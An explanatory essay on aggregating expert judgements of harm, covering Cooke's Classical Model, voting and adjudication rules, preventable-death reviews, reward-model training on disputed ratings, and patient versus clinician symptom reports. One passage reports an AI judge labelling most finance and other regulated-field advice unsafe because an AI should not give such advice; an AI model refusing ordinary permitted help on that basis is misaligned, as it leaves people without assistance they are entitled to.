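Ten experts whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 with one another provide about as much information as 1.8 independent experts (10/5.5). Adding a hundred more experts of the same kind would raise this figure only to 1.98, and no number of them could raise it above 2. Adding one expert whose errors were unrelated to those of the original ten would raise it from 1.8 to about 2.8, provided that the organisers treated the ten as a block instead of giving everyone an equal vote.

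For example, a journal published a review in 2000 that found glyphosate safe, and later retracted it. Every toxicologist who had relied on the review by then shared whatever errors it contained, so treating their opinions as independent would have counted the review many times. To find such overlaps, the organisers can ask each expert which few studies or colleagues most influenced their answer. A correlation of 0.5 between experts' errors may be high for a well-chosen panel. Cooke and colleagues mention work by Kevin Wilson and Malcolm Farrow on older panels, where very few experts had strongly correlated errors.

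### Cooke's Classical Model

In 1988, the mathematician Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed a way to give experts a track record during the study itself, which Cooke called the Classical Model. Analysts have since used it to study nuclear accidents, volcanic eruptions and food poisoning.

The organisers write target questions, which they need answered, and calibration questions, which test the experts. Colson and Cooke advise against calibration questions from an almanac, such as the population of Venice, because experts do no better on those than other people and their answers don't predict how well they will do in their own field. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, prefer questions about the near future of the field, such as a vaccination rate that an official report will publish next month. Most studies have used about ten calibration questions.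 Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 when the experts meet for a day or more and have at most 35 target questions.

For every question, each expert gives a low value, a median and a high value. The expert thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the true answer is below the low value and a 5 per cent chance that it is above the high value. These three values divide the possible answers into four intervals, to which the expert has given chances of 5, 45, 45 and 5 per cent.

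The statistical accuracy score measures how well the true answers fit those chances. The analyst counts how many true answers fell in each interval and calculates

$$2M\sum_{k=1}^{4} s_k \ln\frac{s_k}{p_k}$$

where $M$ is the number of calibration questions, $s_k$ is the share of true answers that fell in interval $k$, and $p_k$ is the share the expert predicted. The score is the probability that an expert whose chances were exactly right would get a result at least this large through bad luck. It runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Here are three experts who each answered ten questions:

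| | Below the low value | Low value to median | Median to high value | Above the high value | Statistical accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Expert A** | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 |
| **Expert B** | 1 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0.39 |
| **Expert C** | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 |

Expert C's ranges were much too narrow, since six of the ten true answers fell outside them. The difference between A's and B's scores means much less. In Hanea and Nane's version of this example, the two gave identical answers except that four of B's medians were exactly right. The method counts an exact hit as falling below the median, so B lost points for being more accurate. Exact hits are rare, but the example shows why Hanea and Nane warn against reading much into differences between good scores.

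An expert could get a good accuracy score by giving enormous ranges, so the model also has an information score. It compares the expert's distribution with one that spreads the probability evenly over all plausible values:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{4} p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{r_k}$$

Here $r_k$ is the width of interval $k$ as a share of the full range, which the analyst usually sets slightly wider than the span of all the experts' answers. If the answer is a percentage and the range is 0 to 100, an expert who gives 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.1, and one who gives 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.6. The analyst averages each expert's scores over the questions.

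An expert's weight is proportional to the product of their accuracy and information scores. Information scores in a panel usually differ by a factor of about three, but accuracy scores differ by factors of thousands or more, so experts can't make up for poor accuracy by giving precise estimates. Experts whose accuracy falls below a cut-off get no weight. The analyst tries different cut-offs and keeps the one that gives the combined distribution the best score on the calibration questions. The cut-off also means that, over many questions, experts earn the most weight by stating what they believe.

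Finally, the analyst uses these weights to average the experts' distributions for each target question, and scores an equally weighted average for comparison. In a common variant, an expert's weight also varies by question and is higher when their range is narrower.

Colson and Cooke describe a study of the harm done by foreign species that ships had carried into the Great Lakes. Nine experts answered 41 target questions and 13 calibration questions. The calibration questions covered matters such as fish catches in 2006, and the experts answered them before the official figures came out. Their accuracy scores ran from 0.45 down to about two in a billion. The performance-weighted combination gave one expert 65 per cent of the weight, another 35 per cent and the rest none. It scored 0.93 for accuracy, compared with 0.04 for the equally weighted combination. The two combinations gave similar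 median estimates of the damage and differed mainly in their 90 per cent ranges, which were on average 34 per cent wider with equal weights.

### How well performance weights work

The score of 0.93 is less impressive than it looks because the analysts had chosen the weights to do well on those same 13 questions. A fairer test is to set the weights using some of the calibration questions and score the combination on the rest. Cooke and colleagues did this for 49 studies done since 2006, with 530 experts and 580 calibration questions. In a study with ten calibration questions, they set the weights using eight, scored the combination on the other two, and repeated this for all 45 ways of choosing the eight. Performance weights had a better combined score (accuracy times information) than equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of a result that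 lopsided would be less than one in a million.

All of the improvement came from narrower ranges. Statistical accuracy was slightly worse with performance weights, averaging 0.43 compared with 0.54 for equal weights. Cooke and colleagues reply that a perfectly accurate expert would average 0.5, so 0.43 is a small loss, and that the gain in information more than compensates. Whether it does depends on what the estimate is for. Somebody setting a budget may accept a little less accuracy for a much tighter range, but if the question is whether a drug could kill people, avoiding surprises may matter most, and this test gives no reason to prefer performance weights for that. The test also measures accuracy only roughly, since it often scores each set of weights on only two or three questions.

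Hemming and colleagues found much the same with the reef groups. Performance weights did not improve the typical group's accuracy score over equal weights, but the best versions of the weighting gave more informative ranges. They conclude that performance weights can help but aren't guaranteed to.

Earlier tests gave conflicting results. Robert Clemen, who first raised the issue, removed one calibration question at a time, recalculated the weights and predicted the missing answer. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be due to chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng used the same method twice and found a significant advantage in 28 studies but none in a larger set of 40. Cooke objects that this method is biased against performance weights. Removing a question that an expert answered badly raises that expert's weight, and the test then uses the higher weight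 to predict the answer the expert got wrong.

Cooke and colleagues also report that performance weights improve single best estimates by 65 per cent. They found that the plain average of the experts' medians typically had 1.65 times the error of the weighted distribution's median. Switching to the weighted median therefore cuts the error by about 39 per cent, not the 65 per cent stated in the paper's introduction. Most of that gain comes from using the median of a combined distribution, since even with equal weights this cuts the error by about 32 per cent. Performance weighting removes roughly another 12 per cent of what is left. The weights also appear to come from the same questions used in the comparison, which overstates their benefit. But weighting has some support from held-out questions. In a test that Colson and Cooke cite, the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth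 than the equally weighted one in 74 per cent of predictions.

Differences in experts' scores might be due to luck, since ten questions are not many. To test this, Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times per study, so that each imaginary expert had a random mixture of the real experts' answers. If the experts differed only by luck, the real panel's average accuracy should beat 95 per cent of the shuffled panels in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. Experts therefore differ in skill, although Cooke and colleagues estimate that luck could account for the differences in about a fifth of the panels.

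They also argue that rejecting luck means rejecting the view that equal weights are at least as good. That doesn't follow, because experts can differ in skill even though a short test can't reliably identify the best ones. One of their own examples shows the problem. In a 2018 study of melting ice sheets, 20 experts answered 16 calibration questions. When the researchers set the weights using different selections of 13 of these questions, eight experts received some weight at least once, and seven of those eight received no weight on some selections and all of it on others. A panel's conclusions could then rest on one person who would have had no say if the organisers had dropped three questions.

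Weighted estimates fairly often rely on a single expert. This happened in 13 of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke reviewed, when the weights were set question by question. Hanea and Nane reply that experts with no weight still contribute, because their answers help set the full range, and that another expert has usually supplied the same knowledge. An organiser should still recalculate the result without the top expert and publish both versions, particularly if the people affected have to accept the conclusion.

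### Costs, transfer and harms without a true answer

Writing calibration questions takes time and knowledge of the field, and specialists who help write them can't then serve on the panel. Cooke and colleagues reply that the hardest work is wording the target questions precisely, which every study should do anyway. In their experience, the greater obstacle is finding analysts who know enough statistics to run and explain the method. For a decision with modest stakes, Hemming and colleagues offer a simpler alternative, which is to recruit a varied group of 5 to 12 people and weight them equally.

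A more serious doubt is whether skill on the calibration questions carries over to the target questions. Researchers have rarely been able to check, because organisers consult experts when the answer is unavailable, and it usually remains so. According to Colson and Cooke, researchers later learned the true answers to the target questions in only two of the 45 studies done up to 2006 and in none of the 33 that followed. Holding back some of the calibration questions as a test shows only that skill carries over from one calibration question to another.

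Skill at one kind of judgment doesn't always carry over to another. Hanea and Nane cite two studies in which experts who were good at giving ranges for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on one another. They therefore want calibration questions in exactly the same format as the target questions and as close as possible in subject. It is reasonable to assume that experts who estimate this year's salmonella cases well will also do well on next year's. The assumption is weak when experts are tested on AI benchmark progress by 2025 and then asked for the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100.

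The model also suits quantities better than one-off events, because a single outcome can't show whether a probability was right. Hanea and Nane note that few studies have used the version for event probabilities, which needs many more calibration questions. Organisers can often turn the event into a quantity, such as how many people in 100 would put off seeking help after the chatbot's reply. Suitable calibration questions might ask what share of a crisis line's callers saw a doctor within a week, with answers taken from figures the crisis line has not yet published. Even then, the scores might not identify anyone worth following. Colson and Cooke note that there may be no experts who can predict an outcome that depends heavily on people's behaviour.

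Questions of value, such as whether a 7 in 100 chance of delayed help is acceptable, have no true answer to score anyone against. If the company gave Dr Haddad more say on those questions because she had scored well on crisis-line statistics, it would be treating skill at estimating numbers as authority over values. Equal weights wouldn't be neutral either, because the result would depend on how many psychiatrists and how many former patients the company had invited.

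## Turning conflicting harm ratings into a verdict

Experts often give a score or a yes-or-no answer instead of a probability. A psychiatrist who flags a chatbot's reply as harmful has judged both how risky it is and how much risk is too much, so counting flags combines the two judgements. Organisers usually take a mean, a median or a vote, or let a senior colleague decide. With three reviewers, the choice of rule for combining their ratings can change the number of flagged cases about sixtyfold.

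### What each rule does to the same ratings

Suppose three psychiatrists score replies from 1 to 5 for safety, and a company withdraws any reply that scores 2 or lower. A psychiatrist who gives a 1 or a 2 has in effect flagged the reply.

| Scores | Mean | Median | Majority | Any single flag | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 1 | 3.7, keep | 5, keep | keep | withdraw | keep |
| 5, 2, 2 | 3, keep | 2, withdraw | withdraw | withdraw | keep |
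| 3, 3, 3 | 3, keep | 3, keep | keep | keep | keep |

With three raters, the median always gives the same verdict as a majority vote, but the mean may not. The second and third replies have the same mean, although two of the three psychiatrists would withdraw the second and nobody would withdraw the third. The mean also treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, which makes little sense if a 1 means that someone will probably die. The median, however, doesn't reflect how far a dissenting rating is from the other two. In the first row it is 5, and would still be 5 if the dissenting psychiatrist had given a 4.

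To compare the voting rules, suppose each reviewer flags a certain kind of case with probability 0.2, independently of the others. The panel then flags this share of such cases:

- if any single flag is enough, $1 - 0.8^3 = 48.8\%$
- if a majority must flag the case, $3 \times 0.2^2 \times 0.8 + 0.2^3 = 10.4\%$
- if all three must flag it, $0.2^3 = 0.8\%$.

Whether 48.8 per cent is too many depends on whether the cases are harmful. Suppose they are harmless, so each reviewer's false alarm rate is 0.2, and suppose each reviewer catches a harmful reply with probability 0.7. Out of 1,000 replies, 20 are harmful.

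| Rule | Harmful replies caught, of 20 | Harmless replies flagged, of 980 |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer alone | 14 | 196 |
| Any single flag | 19 | 478 |
| Majority | 16 | 102 |
| Unanimity | 7 | 8 |

Flagging a reply on any single vote makes sense if a flag only means that a clinician takes a second look. Unanimity makes sense if acting on a flag is expensive and a miss does little damage, which is seldom true of suicidal users. The number of reviewers matters too. With ten reviewers, the any-flag rule would mark 89 per cent of the harmless replies, so a company that hired more reviewers and kept the rule would become much stricter without having decided to. (Some evaluations require two whole panels to agree, such as clinicians and patients, which is also a question of who has authority.)

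These figures assume that reviewers make their mistakes independently. If they all flagged the same cases, every rule would flag 20 per cent of the harmless ones. Real reviewers' mistakes partly overlap. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, letting the more severe reviewer decide gave nearly twice as many worst-case answers as requiring both to agree.

Even the majority rule flags 118 replies in this example, six times the number that are harmful. Harmless replies are so much more common than harmful ones that a modest false alarm rate produces far more false alarms than correct flags.

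### How many hospital deaths are preventable?

The same problem affects estimates of how many patients die because of poor care. In 1999 the US Institute of Medicine reported that medical errors kill between 44,000 and 98,000 hospital patients a year. Doctors produce such figures by reading dead patients' records and judging whether better care would have saved them. *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital* (Kobewka, van Walraven and colleagues, 2017) cites published estimates ranging from 6 to 27 per cent of all hospital deaths.

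In 2001 Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer published a study of how closely doctors agree when they review patient deaths. The doctors assessed 111 deaths at seven US veterans' hospitals and rated 22.7 per cent as at least possibly preventable and 6 per cent as probably or definitely preventable. But in almost every case where one reviewer blamed an error for the death, most of the others disagreed, according to California Healthline's *JAMA Study Refutes IOM Report Estimates of Medical Errors*. Hayward told Patient Safety Alert, in *New report confirms quality problems are extensive* (2001), that many of these "errors" were differences of opinion about difficult decisions in very sick patients.

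*Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals* (Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues, 2016) reanalysed those 111 deaths together with 191 from British hospitals. A single review had a reliability of 0.23 in the American data and 0.27 in the British, so about three quarters of the variation in ratings did not reflect how preventable the deaths were. A hospital would need about 12 independent reviews of a death to judge it with a reliability of 0.8.

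Adding reviewers also lowers the estimate. Hayward, Heisler and colleagues (2007) found in a simulation that a majority vote among three reviewers can overstate the rate of preventable deaths by 50 to 100 per cent, compared with a larger panel of, for example, 50. If three reviewers found a rate of 6 per cent, the larger panel might find 3 or 4. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues used a statistical model to remove the effects of both reviewers' differences in strictness and their inconsistency. In the raw American data, reviewers rated the death probably or definitely preventable in 33 of 383 reviews (8.6 per cent). In the model, the average reviewer would give that rating to fewer than 1 per cent of the deaths.

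Better care could still have saved more than 1 per cent of the patients. The reviewers also estimated, from 0 to 100, how likely better care was to have prevented each death, and their answers averaged 12.4 in the American data and 17.5 in the British. At face value, the American average implies that better care would have saved about 12 in 100 patients, even though hardly any single death was more likely than not to be preventable. As with Hansson's leukaemia patients, there can be victims whom nobody can identify, and a rule that counts only deaths rated above 50 per cent leaves them all out.

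Manaseki-Holland and colleagues advise against reading either figure as a casualty count, because doctors are poor at estimating such probabilities and tend to judge care more harshly when they know it ended badly. They would rather ask reviewers how good the care was and use the answers to compare hospitals.

The best-known figure from the 2001 study is lower still. Hayward and Hofer estimated that only 0.5 per cent of the patients would have lived at least three more months in good cognitive health with optimal care, which newspapers converted into 5,000 to 15,000 deaths a year. The fall from 6 to 0.5 per cent reflects both the correction for disagreement and a stricter question.

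Lucian Leape, who co-wrote the Institute of Medicine report, criticized the study in *How Many Medical Error Deaths Are There Really?* (Leape, 2001). He argued that an error matters whether or not the patient had long to live. He also noted that the patients were elderly veterans, that only 62 of the deaths had more than one review, and that 6 per cent is close to the 8 per cent found by the study behind the 98,000 figure. These are good reasons not to apply the study's results to the whole country. His suspicion that the reviewers wanted to play down the problem is weaker, since they did their reviews in the late 1990s and the death toll became famous only in November 1999. None of his objections gives a reason to trust a count based on one or two reviewers per death, and the British data, from different patients and doctors, showed equally poor agreement.

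### Withholding a verdict when the panel splits

Under the RAND/UCLA appropriateness method, a split panel gives no verdict for or against a procedure. Medical panels use this method to decide for which patients a procedure's expected benefits outweigh its risks. Typically nine experts rate the procedure for each type of patient from 1 (highly inappropriate) to 9 (highly appropriate), first alone and then again after a meeting where they see the whole panel's ratings. The moderator tells them they don't have to agree.

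A nine-member panel disagrees, by the method's standard definition, when at least three members give a rating from 1 to 3 and at least three give a rating from 7 to 9. The verdict then depends on the median and on whether the panel disagrees:

| Median | Without disagreement | With disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 7 to 9 | Appropriate | Uncertain |
| 4 to 6 | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| 1 to 3 | Inappropriate | Uncertain |

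Suppose the ratings are 1, 2, 3, 7, 8, 8, 8, 9 and 9. The median is 8, which would normally make the procedure appropriate, but the three low ratings are enough to make it uncertain. If one of those three had been a 4, the procedure would have been rated appropriate.

Panels of 11 to 13 need four ratings at each end to count as disagreeing, and panels of 14 to 16 need five. Researchers in Madrid later devised a formula that works for any size and is less sensitive to whether somebody gives a 6 or a 7. It takes the gap between the 30th and 70th percentiles of the ratings, and finds disagreement if

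$$\text{gap} > 2.35 + 1.5 \times |5 - m|$$

where $m$ is the midpoint between those two percentiles. For example, six members of a 12-person panel give ratings from 1 to 3, four give a 6 and two go higher. The older definition finds no disagreement, because only two ratings are 7 or above. The percentiles are 2.3 and 6.0, so the gap is 3.7 and the limit is about 3.63, and the formula finds that the panel disagrees.

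The method's main weakness for judging harm is that "uncertain" covers both agreement and disagreement. If all nine experts give a 5, they agree that the benefits and risks are about equal. If four give a 1 and five give a 9, they disagree sharply, and more research may or may not help. Anyone who uses the verdicts therefore also needs to see the ratings.

Disagreements sometimes disappear when the moderator asks the panellists what kind of patient they had in mind. If some were thinking of mild cases and others of severe ones, the moderator divides the category and the panel rates each part separately. The company could likewise ask the psychiatrists to rate a chatbot reply twice, once for a user with family in the next room and once for a user who is alone. It would still need a default for replies that stay disputed, since a rating of "uncertain" doesn't settle what the chatbot should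 send.

### When an adjudicator adds information

Many evaluations send a case to a senior expert when the first two reviewers disagree. If the senior expert reads the same record and is no more accurate than they are, this is equivalent to a majority vote of all three. With a flag rate of 0.2, the first two reviewers both flag 4 per cent of cases and split on 32 per cent. The senior expert flags a fifth of the splits, which brings the total to the same 10.4 per cent that a majority vote gives. Seniority alone is a weak reason to expect a better result, since Boberg and colleagues found that years of experience made no significant difference to how well doctors agreed on a diagnosis.

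An adjudicator adds information by finding out something the reviewers didn't know or by spotting a mistake. She might telephone the patient, obtain a missing test result, or rule on what the form was supposed to mean. The two Hausa speakers who disagreed about garbled replies needed someone with the authority to decide whether harm included a failure to warn. An adjudicator can also settle simple slips easily. In three reviews in the British hospital data, the reviewer called a death definitely preventable but put the chance of preventing it at 5 per cent or less. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues dropped these ratings, but an adjudicator could have asked the reviewers which answer they meant.

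An adjudicator who learns that the patient died knows more about whether harm occurred, but may also judge the earlier care too harshly. She should therefore record her view of the care before she learns the outcome.

Reviewers who hear each other's reasons may still reach an unreliable verdict. Hofer and colleagues reported in 2000 that discussion between reviewers did not improve the reliability of peer review of hospital quality. *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible* (2018) describes a hospital committee that judged the same records twice. The committee was consistent about whether medical care had injured the patient, but only fairly consistent about whether the injury could have been prevented.

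The company can check its adjudicators by having two of them rule separately on some of the disputed cases. If they disagree as often as the first reviewers did, their rulings are just more opinions. The company may still need those rulings to close cases, but it shouldn't use them as the correct answers when it tests a chatbot.

### A majority for every reason but not for the verdict

Voting can also produce a verdict that contradicts the panel's reasons. Suppose three toxicologists assess a solvent under a policy that a harm is unacceptable if it is both severe and likely.

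| | Is the harm severe? | Is it likely? | Is it unacceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicologist 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Toxicologist 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Toxicologist 3 | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

Each toxicologist is consistent, but the panel finds the harm severe and likely and then declines to call it unacceptable. Christian List and Philip Pettit, who analysed this "discursive dilemma" in 2002, proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No procedure can guarantee a complete and consistent set of group answers if it accepts any consistent set of answers from each expert, counts all experts equally, and settles every question by the same rule, based only on the experts' answers to that question.

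The organisers therefore have to choose which questions the panel votes on. The solvent fails if the panel votes on severity and likelihood and the organisers then apply the policy, but it passes if the panel votes only on the final question.

Voting on the reasons catches more real harms than voting on the conclusion, but it also raises more false alarms. Suppose each toxicologist answers each of the first two questions correctly 70 per cent of the time, independently, and then follows the policy. When the harm is severe and likely, voting on the two reasons reaches the right verdict 61 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for voting on the conclusion. When the harm is severe but unlikely, voting on the reasons leads to a wrong verdict against the solvent 17 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for voting on the conclusion.

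Voting on the reasons also gives the organisers an explanation that fits the verdict, which helps if they have to defend it. But it assumes that the policy covers everything relevant. A toxicologist who thinks the solvent is acceptable because the alternatives are worse can express that only in a vote on the conclusion. The two votes can conflict in many ways when a form has six questions, like the one the company gave its three judges. The organisers should choose between them before seeing the answers, just as they should set the cut-off in a Delphi study in advance.

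### What a disputed rating teaches a model

AI developers use harm ratings to test and train their systems. A common method is to show people two replies and ask which is better. A second AI system, called a reward model, learns from these choices to score replies, and the developers then train the chatbot to produce replies that score well.

This process can make a chatbot almost always give the reply that only a narrow majority of raters prefer. In the usual formula, the difference between two replies' scores is the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers the first. If 60 per cent of clinicians prefer reply A to reply B, the difference is $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. Developers usually penalise the chatbot for moving too far from its original behaviour. If the penalty has weight $\beta$, ideal training multiplies the odds of A over B by $e^{0.41/\beta}$. With a weight of 0.1, a chatbot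 that originally gave A and B equally often would give A about 98 per cent of the time. The result would be nearly the same if 95 per cent of the clinicians had preferred A.

When people score single replies instead, a model trained to minimise its squared error learns to predict the mean score. This produces what Jafari and colleagues call "arithmetic compromises" between their psychiatrists' positions. If every reply has the same number of raters, the result is the same whether the developers average the scores first or feed them in one by one. Keeping every rating therefore changes the model only if the developers also change what they train it to predict.

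Outsiders can seldom tell how divided the raters were. Jafari and colleagues cite a review which found that most major papers on this kind of training leave out agreement statistics. OpenAI is a partial exception. It reported in October 2025 that clinicians agreed 71 to 77 per cent of the time on whether ChatGPT's replies in sensitive mental-health conversations were desirable. That range is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the replies they found desirable. An agreement rate of 74 per cent gives a kappa of 0.48 if the clinicians approved of half the replies, but only 0.31 if they approved of three quarters.

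Replacing the clinicians with AI judges doesn't remove the disagreement. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) compares six language models' judgments of the same chatbot replies. The models mostly agreed about requests involving violence or crime. On advice in regulated fields such as finance, Claude Haiku 4.5 called most replies unsafe, on the grounds that an AI shouldn't give such advice, while other judges called nearly all of them safe. A developer who uses one of these models as a judge therefore also adopts its standard for what counts as unsafe.

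The judges' consistency can also be misleading. The model Command-A gave the same safety verdict on translated versions of a reply about finance or a similar topic 98.7 per cent of the time, but its alpha was only 0.09 because it called almost everything safe in every language.

### Keeping the disagreement

Researchers have been looking for alternatives to a single label for several years. *All that Agrees Is Not Gold* (Homan, Serapio-García and Taylor, 2023) compared ratings of 350 chatbot conversations by more than 100 crowd workers with "gold" labels from trust-and-safety specialists, who enforce platforms' rules on harmful content. The disagreements followed patterns in the conversations' structure and content and in the raters' reasons. The paper proposed using the crowd's disagreement as information instead of treating the specialists' labels as the truth.

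Alternatively, a company could train a model to predict the spread of a group's ratings, then send replies with a wide predicted spread to a human reviewer. This helps with finding problems, but it doesn't show whether a wide spread comes from different values, a vague question or careless raters.

Another approach is to predict each person's ratings separately. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans, recruited online and not chosen for expertise, to rate how harmful 150 requests to an AI were, from 0 to 100. They chose many borderline requests, such as a question about which objects the academic literature most often mentions in cases of self-harm. They then gave language models the ratings for 100 of the requests and had them predict the ratings for the other 50. GPT-4.1's predictions for an individual were off by 19.6 points on average when it was given that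 person's own ratings, and by 25.4 points when it was given the group's average ratings instead.

Li and colleagues conclude that personalised methods capture differences that averages hide. Some of those differences may have little to do with values, because a person's past ratings also show how strict they are and whether they avoid the ends of the scale. When the model saw only a written summary of the person's values, drawn from the same ratings, its error was 23.3 points, so the summary gave less than half the benefit of the ratings themselves. Subtracting each person's average rating before the test would show how much of the gain came from strictness alone.

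Raters' demographic and psychological traits helped much less, explaining 2.3 per cent of the variation in ratings, or 6.9 per cent when the researchers included combinations of traits. People who had experienced more abuse online tended to see more harm, for example, but a developer couldn't reconstruct someone's judgements from such traits.

A developer can also choose explicitly whose ratings count. In jury learning, which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, the developer specifies who makes up a jury, for instance that half its members belong to the group a comment insults. A model predicts how individual raters of each kind would judge the comment, and the system reports the jury's typical verdict. When online content moderators chose the juries, 14 per cent of the verdicts changed. The developer has to decide who ought to be on the jury, since the method doesn't settle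 that. With an ordinary average, the mix of raters depends on who happened to sign up.

### The case for a single standard

A company has good reasons to apply one standard even when its experts disagree. Some ratings are mistakes. If a reply recommends a lethal dose and one of three doctors overlooks it, training a model to reproduce that doctor's rating would make it less safe and no fairer. A single published standard also gives auditors something to check and treats users alike.

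Personalised standards are particularly risky for the people a safety rule is supposed to protect. Someone with an eating disorder may sincerely rate advice on extreme fasting as harmless, and a chatbot that adapted to that rating would give them the advice. PluriHarms tests how closely a model predicts a person's ratings, not whether the person would be safer if the model acted on those predictions.

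The case for keeping each expert's score is strongest when the experts have all read a reply correctly but apply different standards. Recording only the winning label hides that the company chose between those standards, and makes the choice hard to revisit. If the company later decides that one psychiatrist's objection should be enough to block a reply, it can apply the new rule to its old data only if it kept the individual scores.

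A company can keep a record of experts' disagreement and still reach a verdict. It can store every score with the rater's reasons, correct the errors it finds, and apply one published rule to decide what its chatbot sends. It can then apply other rules to the same scores and publish how many verdicts change. If a chatbot passes 95 per cent of its safety tests by majority vote but only 70 per cent when any single flag counts as a failure, readers need both figures to know how safe the experts found it.

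## What technical and lived-experience experts each get right

The company needs to know what Joan Mercer's ratings and the psychiatrists' ratings are each good for before it decides how much weight to give them. One way to find out is to have both kinds of expert rate the same thing and then see whose ratings better match what happens next. Cancer researchers have often done this, because a patient on chemotherapy and the clinician treating them can both report the side effects.

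### Who predicts death and who describes daily life

In 2009, Ethan Basch and colleagues published a study of 163 people with lung cancer who were starting chemotherapy at a New York hospital. Before each appointment, the patients used a tablet computer to rate six symptoms and how well they could function. Their oncologists and nurses rated the same things separately. For the symptoms, they used the Common Terminology Criteria for Adverse Events (CTCAE), the US National Cancer Institute's scale for side effects. The researchers followed the patients for an average of a year and about 11 visits each, and 67 patients died during that time.

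Patients generally reported symptoms earlier and more often than clinicians did. For example, 37 per cent of patients reported severe fatigue at some point, but clinicians recorded it in only 17 per cent. Yet the clinicians' ratings better predicted who would die. In the table, a hazard ratio of 2 means that patients who had reached that rating died at twice the rate of those who hadn't.

| Rating | Hazard ratio for death, rated by clinicians (95% interval) | Hazard ratio for death, rated by patients (95% interval) |
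|---|---|---|
| Moderate fatigue | 2.75 (1.54 to 4.91) | 1.46 (0.79 to 2.69) |
| Moderate nausea | 2.07 (1.18 to 3.63) | 1.27 (0.74 to 2.18) |
| Moderate constipation | 1.68 (1.03 to 2.75) | 1.26 (0.74 to 2.13) |
| Severe pain | 2.29 (1.39 to 3.78) | 2.18 (1.22 to 3.89) |
| Performance status of 70 or lower | 6.39 (3.88 to 11.08) | 1.40 (0.84 to 2.35) |

Performance status runs from 0 to 100, and a score of 70 describes someone who can look after themselves but can't work or carry on normal activities. The gap between clinicians and patients on this measure is far too large to be due to chance. Of the patients whom clinicians rated 70 or lower, 77 per cent died during the study, compared with 48 per cent of those who gave themselves such a rating.

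The other gaps are much less certain. If the two estimates for fatigue were independent, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in seven. Patients' and clinicians' reports of severe pain predicted death about equally well.

Basch and colleagues suggest that clinicians reserved severe grades for patients who seemed close to a crisis. A clinician who has just seen a worrying scan may also grade the patient's fatigue as worse. The grade would then predict death well without accurately measuring the patient's fatigue.

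Patients' ratings agreed more closely than clinicians' with two measures of general health, a short questionnaire called the EQ-5D and a single question about overall health. But the patients filled in both measures themselves, which favours them in this comparison, because someone in low spirits could have given gloomy answers throughout. A measure that neither side controlled, such as a record of how far the patients walked each day, would have been fairer.

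Larger studies have since found that patients' reports help predict survival. Quinten, Maringwa and colleagues (2011), in *Patient Self-Reports of Symptoms and Clinician Ratings as Predictors*, analysed 2,279 patients from 14 trials. They used the C-index, roughly how often a model correctly picks which of two patients will live longer. Guessing scores 0.5. A model that included clinicians' ratings of fatigue scored 0.63, and adding the patients' own ratings raised it to 0.67. *Patient-Reported Outcomes as Prognostic Indicators for Overall Survival in Cancer*, a 2025 review of 69 trials with 44,030 patients, also found that patients who reported more pain or nausea tended to die sooner, even after adjustment for clinical differences.

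Clinicians' forecasts are also often inaccurate. In *Performance of clinician prediction of survival in oncology outpatients with advanced cancer*, clinicians predicted survival accurately for 67 patients, too pessimistically for 87 and too optimistically for 46. Those 46 had reported more pain and fatigue and poorer physical functioning than the others, which suggests that the clinicians made too little use of what patients could tell them.

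### Side effects that clinicians miss

*Symptomatic Toxicities Experienced During Anticancer Treatment* (Di Maio, Gallo and colleagues, 2015) compared patients' and physicians' reports for 1,090 people in three cancer trials. It counted a side effect as missed if the patient reported it during the first three rounds of treatment but the physician never recorded it in those rounds.

| Side effect | Missed, among all patients who reported it | Missed, among patients who had it "very much" |
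|---|---|---|
| Loss of appetite | 74.4% | 50.0% |
| Constipation | 69.3% | 44.2% |
| Hair loss | 65.2% | 42.7% |
| Diarrhoea | 50.8% | 24.1% |
| Vomiting | 47.3% | 13.0% |
| Nausea | 40.7% | 25.8% |

Doctors missed some side effects that they could see, such as hair loss, so not every omission happened because only the patient could notice the effect. Di Maio and colleagues suggest that physicians pay less attention to effects that wouldn't change the treatment. Doctors may also have left out a loss of appetite because they blamed it on the cancer. In that case, the doctor and patient agree that the harm occurred but disagree about its cause.

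If physicians miss side effects equally often with two drugs, a comparison between the drugs can still be fair. But the published rate of side effects for each drug will be too low, and a patient deciding whether to take one of them needs an accurate rate.

Atkinson, Ryan and colleagues (2016), in *The Association between Clinician-Based Common Terminology Criteria for Adverse Events (CTCAE)*, reviewed 28 studies and found poor to moderate agreement between patients and clinicians in 21 of them. Agreement seems to be better on symptoms that other people can observe. In *Discordance between clinician- and patient-reported outcomes during radiotherapy for brain metastases*, agreement was highest for vomiting and seizures and lowest for worry and depression. Part of that difference may come from the study's measure of agreement, Gwet's AC2, which tends to be high for symptoms that few patients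 have.

Some of the gap between clinicians' and patients' ratings comes from how researchers match them. *Concordance between clinician-reported toxicities and patient-reported symptom severity* (Filis, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1,566 patients, found that clinicians graded fatigue lower than patients did in 36 to 54 per cent of cases. For mucositis, an inflammation of the lining of the mouth, the figure was as high as 70.8 per cent. But the study compared clinicians' grades for mucositis with patients' answers to a question about dry mouth, so the two groups were rating different things.

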